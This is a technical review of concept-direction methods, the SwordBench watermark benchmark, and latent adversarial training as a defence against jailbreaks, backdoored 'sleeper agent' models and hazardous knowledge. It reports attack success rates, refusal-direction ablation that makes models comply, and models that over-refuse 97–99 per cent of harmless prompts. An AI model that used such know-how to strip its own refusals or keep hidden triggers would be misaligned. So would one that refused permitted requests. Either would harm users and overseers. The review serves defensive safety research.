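In the formula, the directions agree when μμᵀ is large compared with C and differ when the pairs vary too much in other respects. The gap stayed about the same from 10 training pairs to 200, which indicates that tomography finds a different direction in the difficult cases, rather than making errors that more data would reduce. Henry also ran the version that subtracts the average, but doesn't treat it as a way of finding the concept because it finds whatever varies most from pair to pair.

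Even a correctly estimated v isn't always the best detector. On the same data, logistic regression scored 0.998 on average and the difference in means 0.965. Logistic regression added only 0.002 in the 54 of 102 combinations where the difference in means scored at least 0.99, but 0.119 in the 22 where it scored below 0.95. In these weak cases, which included causation, authorisation and the severity of threats, the concept was easy to detect linearly, but not along the line between the class averages. Variation between contexts along v can also obscure the concept. A classifier can correct for this by using other directions, much as LEACE measures a concept along one direction and edits along another. Better pairing can't remove this limit, because the limit comes from how the network arranges its activations.

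The pairs also determine what the direction means. Thirty-one people checked samples of Henry's pairs and found that, for moral valence, causation and deception, many negative sentences expressed the opposite of the concept rather than lacking it. For example, a sentence about a kind act might be paired with one about a cruel act instead of a morally neutral one. Both methods will find a stable direction in such data, but it runs from bad to good and may be a poor measure of whether a sentence has any moral content.

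Henry suggests that principal components of differences are more useful when the pairs are not matched, when one wants several directions at once, or when a single direction doesn't describe the concept well. The last two cases are reasonable, since the difference in means of two classes gives only one direction. The derivation doesn't support the case for unmatched pairs, because poor matching adds 2Σ to the matrix from which tomography takes its direction and leaves the difference in means unchanged. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found, in images, that tomography could remove a watermark's effect only when it had counterfactual pairs.

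## The image benchmark that compared paired and unpaired data

SwordBench contains the most direct test of how pairing affects tomography, because Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the method on the same watermarks with matched pairs and with unmatched ones. Their main results show the effect of pairing less clearly, because the matched pairs come from photographs with an artificial change, such as a watermark, and the random pairs come from ordinary photographs, which differ in much besides pairing.

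### Three models and sixteen methods

The benchmark uses three image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match pictures with text, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. Each turns a photograph into a vector of 768 numbers. Zaigrajew and colleagues froze the models and trained a small classifier on these vectors for each task, such as telling cats from goldfish. They then extracted a concept direction from up to 500 examples with the concept and the same number without it, projected it out of the vectors, and passed the edited vectors to the classifier.

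Some of the sixteen methods use the weights of a linear classifier as the direction. The most successful of these at detection is the linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. Other methods use simple statistics, such as the difference in means or medians. Principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations and tomography form a separate small group. Several methods also have a version that first passes the activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activation's 768 numbers with 64 active features out of 24,576.

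The sixteen methods are not all distinct. Zaigrajew and colleagues prove that FastCAV and PatCAV reduce to the difference in means when the two classes are the same size, as they are here.

The benchmark excludes two of the main erasure methods, INLP and LEACE. INLP needs a suitable number of rounds for each concept, and LEACE needs a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate in 768 dimensions from about as many examples. The benchmark therefore compares directions under one simple edit and is not designed to find the best way to erase a concept.

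### Measuring detection, damage and recovery

AUC, the detection measure used in AxBench, is how often an example with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The benchmark also reports F1, which requires a cut-off score for deciding whether the concept is present.

Two further measures concern overlap between concepts. Maximum similarity is the highest cosine similarity between a concept's direction and that of any other concept in the dataset. Cross-concept robustness is the share of a direction's AUC that remains after projecting out whichever other concept lowers it most. High robustness can mislead when a direction doesn't detect its concept, because there is no detection for the projection to reduce. On one dataset of birds, tomography with DINOv2 had a robustness of 1.00 even though its AUCs were 0.47 and 0.54, close to the 0.5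 expected by chance.

Collateral damage is the loss of accuracy on examples that never had the concept:

collateral damage = accuracy before projection − accuracy after projection

Ideally it is zero. The main results give its absolute value, so they don't distinguish a loss from a gain.

Steering disparity measures whether the edit undoes the harm that the concept caused. It requires a clean copy of every affected image:

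steering disparity = (clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with the concept)

Suppose a classifier recognises 45 of 50 clean cats, but only 37 when the photographs have a watermark. If projection raises the 37 to 44, the disparity is (45 − 44)/(45 − 37), or 0.125. A disparity of 0 means full recovery and 1 means no recovery. If projection lowers the 37 to 30, the disparity is about 1.9, and any value above 1 means that projection made the classifier less accurate on the watermarked photographs.

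Ordinary photographs have no clean copies, so Zaigrajew and colleagues couldn't measure steering disparity for them. Without that measure, low collateral damage is hard to interpret, because projecting out a random direction in 768 dimensions would usually do almost no damage but wouldn't remove the concept either.

### Random pairs of ordinary photographs

The largest test on real photographs uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. The classifier predicts the attribute "male", and the results are averages over the other 39. Collateral damage is measured in percentage points.

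| Method | AUC, DINOv2 | AUC, CLIP | AUC, SigLIP | Damage, DINOv2 | Damage, CLIP | Damage, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomography, random pairs | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 2.8 | 33.9 | 25.1 |
| PCA, no pairs | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 32.9 |
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Linear SVM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Tomography was the worst detector in all three models. The maximum similarity of its directions averaged between 0.91 and 0.96, so a typical attribute's direction was almost the same as that of some other attribute. One would expect this if the method mostly returned the main ways faces differ, whatever attribute the researchers asked about. In CLIP and SigLIP, projecting out these directions made the classifier much worse at telling men from women, which suggests that sex was one of those differences. The damage was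 small in DINOv2, but tomography also detected the attributes less well in that model than in the other two, so its directions may have been irrelevant to the task.

The difference in means also did considerable damage, partly because 99.96 per cent of the people with moustaches in the training photographs are labelled male. The average difference between faces with and without a moustache therefore includes much of the average difference between men and women, and projecting it out removes both.

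The SVM's low damage is harder to judge, because the SVM may have separated each attribute from sex or may have removed little of either. The watermark experiment described below provides some evidence for the second possibility. Projecting out the SVM's direction did no collateral damage there, but in one case it left 83 per cent of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

Avitan and colleagues measured how well CelebA attributes could still be predicted after stronger edits, while limiting side effects to five percentage points. After LEACE, "attractive" could still be predicted 15.3 points better than the floor for complete erasure, and black hair 10.7 points better. After INLP, the figures were 17.7 and 8.3. Some attributes were easier to erase, and both methods reduced baldness to the floor. A single projection probably leaves at least as much of the harder attributes, and measuring collateral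 damage doesn't show how much remains.

Results from other photographs were similar. In pictures of skin lesions, where the concepts were distractions such as hairs and rulers, tomography had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.63, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the SVM. There were only four such concepts, and most differences in collateral damage were too uncertain to rank the methods.

A dataset of birds shows that partial matching may not be enough. The concept was the background, land or water, but random sampling gave directions that followed the kind of bird instead. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore took both groups from the same kind of bird, such as land birds in front of land and land birds in front of water. Tomography's AUC was still only 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.84 to 0.97 for the difference in means. The researchers consider this dataset low in quality, and one of its groups had only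 56 training photographs.

One experiment tested whether removing concepts from real photographs was useful. The training photographs showed animals in their usual surroundings, and the test photographs showed them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. Training CLIP's classifier with the background directions projected out raised its test accuracy by 1.9 points using directions from the SVM and by 1.4 points using the difference in means. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points using directions from tomography.

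More data would probably not have improved tomography's results. On CelebA, they levelled off at around 300 examples per class, while those of the SVM and logistic regression were still improving at 500. The overall results agree with what Wu and colleagues found with random pairs in text.

### The same watermark with and without matched pairs

The watermark experiment gives a fairer test of pairing because the concept and the images can stay the same while the pairing changes. Zaigrajew and colleagues laid a transparent word over photographs from ten classes, including cats, huskies, churches and goldfish. They trained the classifier on photographs marked with the name of their own class, which taught it to rely on the word. Then they tested it on cats marked "husky" and goldfish marked "church".

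The misleading word reduced CLIP's accuracy by 42 percentage points on cats and 24 on goldfish, and SigLIP's by 16 and 12. It didn't reduce DINOv2's accuracy, probably because DINOv2 hadn't learned to connect pictures with text. The recovery results therefore cover only CLIP and SigLIP.

The benchmark compared three ways of choosing examples. Two used matched pairs of the same photograph with and without the watermark, drawn either from the affected class alone or from all ten classes. The third used unmatched data, with the watermark added to one set of photographs and a different set used as the clean examples. The table gives the steering disparity for each, where 0 is full recovery.

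| Test | Tomography: matched, one class | Tomography: matched, all classes | Tomography: unmatched | Difference in means: matched, all classes | Difference in means: unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Husky" on cats, CLIP | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "Husky" on cats, SigLIP | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| "Church" on goldfish, CLIP | 0.20 | 0.00 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| "Church" on goldfish, SigLIP | 0.42 | 0.15 | 2.2 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

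Tomography undid most or all of the harm in every test when it used matched pairs from all classes, but increased the harm in every test when it used unmatched examples. On CLIP's goldfish, for example, the watermark made the classifier get 12 fewer photographs right out of 50. After projection with the unmatched direction, it got about 43 fewer right than it had on the clean photographs. The unmatched direction also somewhat worsened classification of clean images in all four tests, whereas the matched one did not. The unmatched direction's AUC was 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for matched pairs.

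The difference in means, which doesn't depend on pairing, hardly changed. The SVM did equally well or slightly better with unmatched examples. Unmatched data could still yield a useful direction, so the failure was specific to tomography.

Matched pairs from the affected class alone were less reliable. They worked well for cats but left a fifth of the harm for goldfish in CLIP and two-fifths in SigLIP. Under the same conditions, logistic regression and PCA removed all of the harm for goldfish in CLIP. Pairs from many classes may help because they capture how the watermark affects different kinds of picture.

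### How large tomography's lead is

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that only tomography consistently achieved the best recovery on watermarks. Their main table supports this for "husky" on SigLIP's cats, where the disparity was 0.04 for tomography, 0.09 for the difference in medians, 0.11 for the difference in means and 0.39 for the SVM.

The test used 50 cat photographs, so a 16-point drop is only eight photographs. Tomography's lead of 0.05 over the difference in medians is therefore an average of 0.4 photographs (0.05 × 8) over five runs. The figures are consistent with tomography leaving one of the eight errors uncorrected in two runs and the difference in medians doing so in four. For "church" on SigLIP's goldfish, both methods had a disparity of 0.15, or about one of the six errors.

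The results for CLIP are stronger evidence. The "husky" watermark caused 21 errors in CLIP, and tomography recovered the full loss in accuracy in every run. The next best method, PCA, had an average disparity of 0.18, or about four errors, and its results varied a lot between runs. On CLIP's goldfish, tomography again recovered the full loss, but two other methods came within about one photograph of doing so.

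The comparison is based on a total of 47 errors that two models made on the same 100 photographs. The five runs used different training examples but the same test photographs, so small error bars don't show that the ranking would hold for another 100 photographs of cats and goldfish.

The lead over the SVM is more convincing. With CLIP, the SVM left about 17 of the 21 errors for cats and five of the 12 for goldfish. With SigLIP, it left three of the eight for cats and four of the six for goldfish. The SVM did worse in all four cases, and most of the gaps are larger than a single photograph could explain.

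### Matched pairs of damaged images

The other artificial data shows that matched pairs aren't enough for tomography. Zaigrajew and colleagues added shot noise (a kind of grain) or glass blur to photographs from the same ten classes, and again kept the clean originals.

| Steering disparity | Tomography | PCA | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise, SigLIP | 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Glass blur, SigLIP | 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
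| Shot noise, CLIP | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Glass blur, CLIP | 2.67 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Shot noise, DINOv2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.97 |
| Glass blur, DINOv2 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 1.03 |

Tomography's edit made the classifier worse in five of the six tests and did almost nothing in the sixth. Tomography also failed to detect damage to the images reliably. In SigLIP, its AUC was 0.55 for noise and 0.50 for blur, while every other method scored 1.0.

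The paper also states that PCA achieves optimal recovery on these corruptions, but its results contradict this. A disparity of 0.93 means that 93 per cent of the lost accuracy was not recovered. AurA, which edits only selected neurons, did better than PCA on blur in SigLIP, with a disparity of 0.81. The lowest disparity on this data was PCA's 0.70 for noise in CLIP. The caption to the main results describes AurA and the difference in medians as performing well on both kinds of artificial data, but their disparities on corruptions in SigLIP ranged from 0.81 to 0.96.

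Any direction may have been limited in what it could achieve here. A transparent watermark leaves most of the picture visible, so removing its effect can recover what the model had already recognised. Noise and blur destroy detail, so if the model never extracted the shape of the animal's ears, projecting out "blurriness" won't supply it.

### How a weak detector can undo a watermark

Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that tomography recovered the lost accuracy without separating watermarked from clean images very well. For "husky" in SigLIP, its F1 was only 0.51, compared with 0.89 for the SVM. F1 exaggerates this difference because it depends on the cut-off and on how common the concept is. For example, tomography scored an F1 of 0.73 on blurred images with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Its AUC for "husky" was 0.81, so the direction contained some information about the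 watermark. The difference in means had a higher AUC of 0.98 but recovered slightly less accuracy.

A direction can be used to detect a watermark only if the watermark's effect along it is large compared with the ordinary variation between photographs. That variation doesn't matter for removing the watermark's harm, which only requires the direction to line up with the part of the effect that misleads the classifier.

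The earlier example with four points shows that projecting out a direction with a higher AUC can remove less of the difference between examples with and without the concept. The direction (1, −1) has a perfect AUC, but the two groups still differed after it was projected out. Projecting out (1, 0) made them identical, even though its AUC is only 0.75, since the examples with the concept score 4 and −2 along it and those without score 2 and −4.

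*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) found the same conflict in real image models. The researchers made pairs of images with and without an artificial concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and measured how the activations changed. In the 13 convolutional layers of a standard vision network, the difference in means was closer to the actual change than the SVM's direction was, although the SVM separated the two groups better. An SVM can separate groups better by tilting away from directions in which unrelated features vary, but this also moves it away from the concept. That probably explains why the SVM in SwordBench detected the watermark so well but removed so little of its effect.

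It doesn't explain why tomography recovered more than the difference in means. With matched pairs, the difference in means is exactly the watermark's average effect. If the watermark had the same effect on every photograph, projecting this direction out of both activations in a pair would make them identical. The remaining errors probably occur because the effect varies between photographs.

Suppose the watermark adds (3, s) to an activation. The first number represents the presence of writing on the picture, which the classifier ignores. The second number, s, is evidence that the picture shows a husky, and it ranges from 0 to 4 with an average of 2. The difference in means is then (3, 2). If we project out this direction when s is 4, about (−0.9, 1.4) of the watermark's effect remains, including about a third of the false evidence for a husky. Projecting out (0, 1) instead leaves (3, 0),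 which removes all the false evidence. But (0, 1) would be a poor detector of the watermark, because photographs already differ in how much their subjects look like huskies.

Tomography would return (0, 1) in this example if the software subtracted the average difference before looking for the principal component, since s is the only thing that varies. This is an inference, and the benchmark doesn't test it, but several of the results fit:

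- With matched pairs from all classes, tomography's AUC on watermarks was 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.98 or 0.99 for the difference in means. If the calculation had kept the average, the two directions would probably have been much closer, as they were in Henry's matched sentences.
- PCA without pairs detected noise and blur perfectly in CLIP and SigLIP, so the damage must have been a major source of variation in the activations. Matched pairs should have made it even easier to find, but tomography's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.76.
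- On CLIP's cats with unmatched examples, PCA had an AUC of 0.91 and a disparity of 0.05. Tomography scored 0.55 and 1.3, although labelled pairs should give the watermark more weight than no pairs at all.

The comparison with PCA isn't exact, because the benchmark reports the better of two PCA versions. Tomography's poor results on CelebA, where PCA also did better without pairs, suggest the same conclusion.

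If this explanation is right, SwordBench exaggerates how much tomography depends on matched pairs. Subtracting the average would have removed most of the watermark's signal, and only matched pairs would have left its variation visible. A version that kept the average, or mixed the order of subtraction, might recover CLIP's cats from unmatched examples. This would be less likely to work in SigLIP, where PCA without pairs also failed to find the watermark and its disparities on the unmatched data were about 3.5. The researchers promised to release their code, which would make this easy to check.

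## Whether latent adversarial training needs paired completions

Latent adversarial training can work without pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. In the one direct comparison, training against an adversary that pushed the model toward a bad answer protected better against some attacks than training against one that only pushed it away from the good answer. But that comparison doesn't show whether the bad answer has to be an answer to the same prompt.

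### What each version needs

Untargeted latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues used, needs only prompts and good outputs. The targeted version, as Sheshadri and colleagues define it, needs one dataset of desirable behaviour and one of undesirable behaviour. In most of their experiments, the two datasets contain paired answers, but the definition doesn't require pairing. To remove hazardous knowledge, for example, they used technical documents as the text to forget and unrelated encyclopedia text as the text to retain.

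The good and bad answers in a pair share a perturbation, so both must be able to come after the same prompt, but the procedure doesn't require the bad answer to be a sensible reply to that prompt.

### Three experiments with different kinds of pair

To train models to resist jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues built triples of a harmful request, a compliant answer and a refusal. The language model Mistral-7B wrote the requests, and the researchers grouped them by similarity and kept one from each group. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral trained to be helpful, wrote the compliant answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals. Because the compliant answer and the refusal come from different models, they probably differ in style as well as in compliance.

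The researchers began with refusal training without an adversary. This training makes the refusal more likely and the compliant answer less likely. They then added attacks on the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and finally attacks on four later layers. The table shows how often each jailbreak produced a harmful answer from Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks on token vectors | With attacks on later layers too |
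|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 17.7% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 27.7% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| AutoPrompt | 8.2% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot | 20.8% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the attacks on token vectors. The attacks on later layers added little by this measure, but their effect was larger under a second automatic grader, with PAIR's success rate falling from 17.7 to 5.0 per cent at the last step. R2D2, which trains on adversarial text, gave broadly similar protection but needed about 700 times as much computation. All these versions used the same triples, so the results show that the method works with paired answers, but not how much the pairing contributes.

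The backdoor experiment used preference pairs. Five models gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed a defender wouldn't know the keyword and would have only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. They therefore took both answers in each pair from an Anthropic dataset of preferred and rejected replies, and never used the backdoored models' own harmful answers.

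They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good answer y more likely relative to the bad answer ỹ. If P is the model's probability for an answer and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, the loss is

−log σ(β log[P(y)/P₀(y)] − β log[P(ỹ)/P₀(ỹ)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The adversary minimises the same loss with the two answers swapped. Pairing matters more directly here than in the jailbreak experiment, because the loss depends on the difference between the two terms.

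A reward model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. When the prompt contained the keyword, the average score over the five models was −9.3 before training, −6.3 after DPO alone and 1.9 after DPO with latent perturbations. Using another team's guesses at the keywords raised the last score to 2.6. Compared with DPO alone, adding latent perturbations lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than a percentage point.

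This is strong evidence that the bad answers don't have to come from the failure itself, but weaker evidence that the backdoors were gone. The models trained with latent perturbations scored 3.9 on average without the keyword, and adding it still lowered their average by about two points and one model's score by almost four. Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful triggers, therefore seems too strong.

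The Harry Potter experiment had the most closely matched pairs. Each pair consisted of a passage from the books and a rewritten version with generic details in place of those specific to the series. Training made the generic text more likely and the original less likely, while the adversary was optimized to make the original more likely. The researchers used GPT-4 to rate how much the model's continuations revealed about the books, and converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

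On ordinary prompts, the score fell from 0.533 to 0.042 with the paired training alone, and to 0.027 when latent perturbations were added. The perturbations made more difference when the prompt included a summary of the series, lowering the score from 0.116 to 0.039. They also reduced MMLU accuracy from 45.6 to 43.9 per cent.

In a variant of this experiment, the researchers used the pairs to shape the attack, which brings the method closer to tomography. They ran principal component analysis on activations from the original and generic passages, then let the adversary move further along directions in which those activations varied more. This variant removed less of the model's knowledge of Harry Potter and did less harm to its general abilities. However, the researchers also restricted how the weights could change, so the shaped attack may not have caused either effect.

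### Taking the bad answer away from the adversary

Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted attacks on Llama-3-8B. The untargeted attacks were designed only to stop the model from producing its refusal. Both versions included attacks on token vectors. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | Untargeted | Targeted |
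|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The targeted and untargeted versions did about equally well against AutoPrompt and many-shot jailbreaks. Against prefilling and GCG, the untargeted version did worse than refusal training without an adversary. But it harmed general abilities less than the targeted version did. Compared with refusal training, MMLU accuracy fell by 0.3 points with the untargeted version and by 2.6 points with the targeted one.

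One likely reason for the difference in protection is that a model can fail to refuse in many ways. An untargeted adversary may find it easiest to make the model produce nonsense, and a model that learns to refuse despite those perturbations may still comply under others. A targeted adversary has a harmful answer to aim for, so it searches for perturbations that make the model comply.

The comparison supports giving the adversary a target, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because removing the bad answers changes the adversary's goal as well as its data. The experiment may not have removed the bad answers completely, since Sheshadri and colleagues describe a change only to the adversary. The model's training may still have used those answers to make compliance less likely.

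### Many attacks and no bad answers

Later work shows that an adversary can do well without bad answers if it can find useful perturbations another way. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) argues that aiming at fixed bad answers exposes a model to too few kinds of failure. Its adversary learns a set of vectors from harmful prompts alone. It adds each vector at every token in an early layer and averages the resulting change in a later layer's activations over the prompts. These averages form the columns of a matrix C, and the adversary chooses the vectors to maximize C's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values).

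This favours changes that are large and different from one another. Two average changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only √2 if they are identical. A vector must also have a similar effect on different prompts, or its changes will partly cancel in the average. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts under all these vectors, so it still needs good answers as targets.

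Chen and colleagues compared this with targeted latent adversarial training and with Yu and colleagues' method, which removes the refusal direction during training and doesn't need bad answers either. The table gives the average harmfulness score (lower is better) over seven jailbreaks.

| Model | Original | Targeted | Removing the refusal direction | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
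| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

Removing the refusal direction worked about as well as targeted training, and the target-free adversary worked better than both. On Qwen and Llama-3, target-free training also caused the fewest refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, out of the three methods. Llama-3 originally refused 10.0 per cent of these prompts, compared with 19.5 per cent after target-free training and 38.4 per cent after targeted training. Mistral refused few of them after any of the methods, and slightly fewer after training that removed the refusal direction (3.6 per cent) than after target-free training (4.2 per cent).

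The comparison may have put the targeted method at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues describe its adversary as finding a single vector at each step, but Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary finds a separate vector for each prompt token at each attacked layer. If the comparison used the single-vector version, it underestimates what paired answers can achieve.

In a further experiment on Qwen, Chen and colleagues found that training against 64 dissimilar vectors protected the model as well as training against all 512. Both did better than training against one vector aimed at a fixed bad answer. They attribute the difference to the diversity of the attacks, but the single vector also differed from the others in having a target. To separate these explanations, one would also need to train against one vector without a target, and against 64 such vectors that are similar to each other.

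### Sixty-six statements about personality

Two papers from 2026 keep the targeted adversary but replace harmful requests with statements from personality questionnaires. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* followed in July. It has four of the same authors and uses the same name for the method, but doesn't cite the first paper.

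Both papers use 66 statements, but the sets differ. The May version has 45 desirable statements, which the model should agree with, and 21 undesirable ones, which it should disagree with. The July version uses only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", so the good answer is always "I do not agree with this statement".

The July paper compares its 66 statements with the 4,947 harmful prompts used in ordinary targeted training, a 75-fold reduction. The May paper claims a reduction of more than 1,000-fold because it also counts about 150,000 harmless examples that the ordinary method uses to preserve a model's abilities.

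These are still formally paired completions, since every statement has a good answer and a bad one. But in the July version every statement has the same two answers, so shuffling the answers among the statements would leave the data unchanged. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor defence also used a fixed bad answer, "Sure", for most models. A targeted adversary can therefore be useful even when its bad answer isn't specific to the prompt.

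The personality method works better on some models than on others. In Le and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rates of six kinds of attack, including plain harmful requests, from 12–27 per cent to 0–6 per cent. Ordinary targeted training did about as well, but it reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.4 to 45.8 per cent, while the personality version reduced it only to 73.7 per cent.

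The method hardly helped on Llama-2-7B. The success rate of the GCG jailbreak fell from 40 to 34 per cent, and that of TAP, another jailbreak, fell from 21 to 20 per cent. A version tuned for robustness reduced GCG's success rate to 16 per cent, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 0.78 to 0.60. The May paper also reports that the largest loss of ability was 0.9 per cent, although Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.794 to 0.734.

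Refusing too much was a more serious problem. On 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful, Llama-3 refused 97.3 per cent after the May version of the training and 99.6 per cent after ordinary targeted training. A model that refuses 97 per cent of these prompts isn't distinguishing them from harmful ones, though Le and colleagues present the lower rate as better calibration.

The July version did better on the same test with another model, Qwen3-8B. It raised the share of prompts the model refused from 53 to 66 per cent, while ordinary targeted training raised it to 99 per cent. The better result may not come from the new statements, because the model also changed.

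The July paper also tried the method on Mistral-7B, a model with less safety training, without adjusting any settings. GCG's success rate fell from 78 to 3 per cent, but plain harmful requests still worked 33 per cent of the time, down from 79. After the training, plain requests worked more often than any of the five jailbreaks. The paper's average reduction of 82 per cent overstates the protection, because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

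Both papers also trained with the wrong answers to test whether the traits mattered. When Le and colleagues reversed the desired answers, TAP succeeded against Llama-3 38 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent for the original model. In the July paper, however, Qwen eventually resisted plain harmful requests even after training with reversed answers or with statements about artistic interests and sociability, though these versions damaged its abilities much more. A low attack success rate alone therefore does not show that a model has acquired the intended traits, because a model that has lost some general ability may also give fewer harmful answers.

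One of these variants, which randomly reassigned "agree" and "do not agree" among a mixture of desirable and undesirable statements, comes close to a test of pairing. When plain harmful requests succeeded no more than 5 per cent of the time, the main version kept at least 19 per cent more of its score on a short form of MMLU than this variant did. But the shuffling marked the wrong answer as the good one for some statements, so the training rewarded behaviour the researchers wanted to remove. A test of pairing would have to keep the good answers correct.

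### How to test pairing alone

No published experiment appears to have kept the objective fixed and broken only the pairing. This would be simple to test with Sheshadri and colleagues' triples, by leaving every harmful request with its own refusal but giving it the compliant answer to a different request. For example, a request for help forging a cheque might get instructions for picking a lock as its compliant answer. The prompts, answers and formulas would all stay the same.

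The mismatch would make the adversary's task harder, since it would have to change the subject as well as bring out compliance. Suppose compliance and the change of subject lie along perpendicular directions, and the loss is three times as steep along the subject direction. The best perturbation of size ε then points along (1, 3), so its component along compliance is only ε/√10, or about 0.32ε, whereas with matched answers it could be the full ε. Random pairs cause much the same problem for tomography, where differences in context can outweigh the concept.

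The effect on training might still be small. The change of subject varies from prompt to prompt, while the push towards compliance stays the same, so the model might learn mostly to resist that push. Compliant answers to different requests also tend to begin in similar ways. A single value of ε could make mismatched answers look useless when the adversary only needs a larger perturbation, so the experiment should try several values.

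A second complication is that the training also uses the bad answer, which the term −log(1 − p) discourages. Instructions for picking a lock are a very unlikely reply to a question about cheques, so their probability p would be close to 0 and the term would have almost no effect unless the adversary had made them much more likely. To tell whether pairing matters for the attack or for the training, one could train four models: one with matched answers in both, one with matched answers only in the attack, one with matched answers only in the training, and one with mismatched answers in both.

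It would also help to include a version with the same bad answer, such as "Sure", for every request. If this worked as well as matched answers, developers could stop writing a harmful answer for every prompt. If mismatched answers also worked well, developers could reuse harmful text they already had. The tests would need to cover both jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound harmful, since several of the methods above gained some of their robustness by refusing too much.

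## Whether training removes the direction or reshapes it

Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that latent adversarial training would remove the circuitry behind an unwanted behaviour, where ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses it. After experiments on jailbreaks, backdoors and dangerous knowledge, they wrote that the results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis. They measured what the trained models did and how easily the models relearned, and left the study of mechanisms to later work.

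A model may stop misbehaving because it no longer represents the concept that the behaviour depends on. It may still represent the concept but use it differently, as in the earlier linear example, where training changed the later layers and the concept stayed in the activations. Or it may have kept the whole mechanism and learned an extra step that blocks the output. Only the first case and some versions of the second would count as removing circuitry.

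Refusal is a separate case because developers want the model to keep refusing harmful requests, and it must detect them to do so. Training can therefore succeed and still leave a refusal direction. It fails if refusals depend so heavily on that one direction that projecting it out makes the model comply.

### The refusal direction after training

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues looked for this dependence in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained against attacks on its token vectors (embedding-space training), and one given untargeted latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. They expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions.

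To check, they subtracted the activations for 100 harmless requests from those for 100 harmful ones. They split the differences into perpendicular components using singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis. The table shows how much of the variation each component explained.

| Model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% |
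| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% |

The differences had become more concentrated, with two components explaining about 74 per cent of the variation, compared with 54 per cent before. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as a more compact, two-dimensional representation of refusal.

The second component may have little to do with refusal, though. The "pairs" were unrelated requests, such as one for a script to exploit software and one for tips on staying healthy, so the differences include topic, wording and everything else that varies between randomly paired requests. Singular value decomposition doesn't subtract the average, so the first component probably lies close to the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. The second is perpendicular to the first and could reflect any other variation among requests. Its share could also have grown because the variation in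 other directions shrank. Editing activations along the second component would show whether it affects refusal, but the researchers edited only along the difference in means.

They projected that direction out of each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They also tried directions taken from the other models.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The direction from the latent-trained model |
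|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

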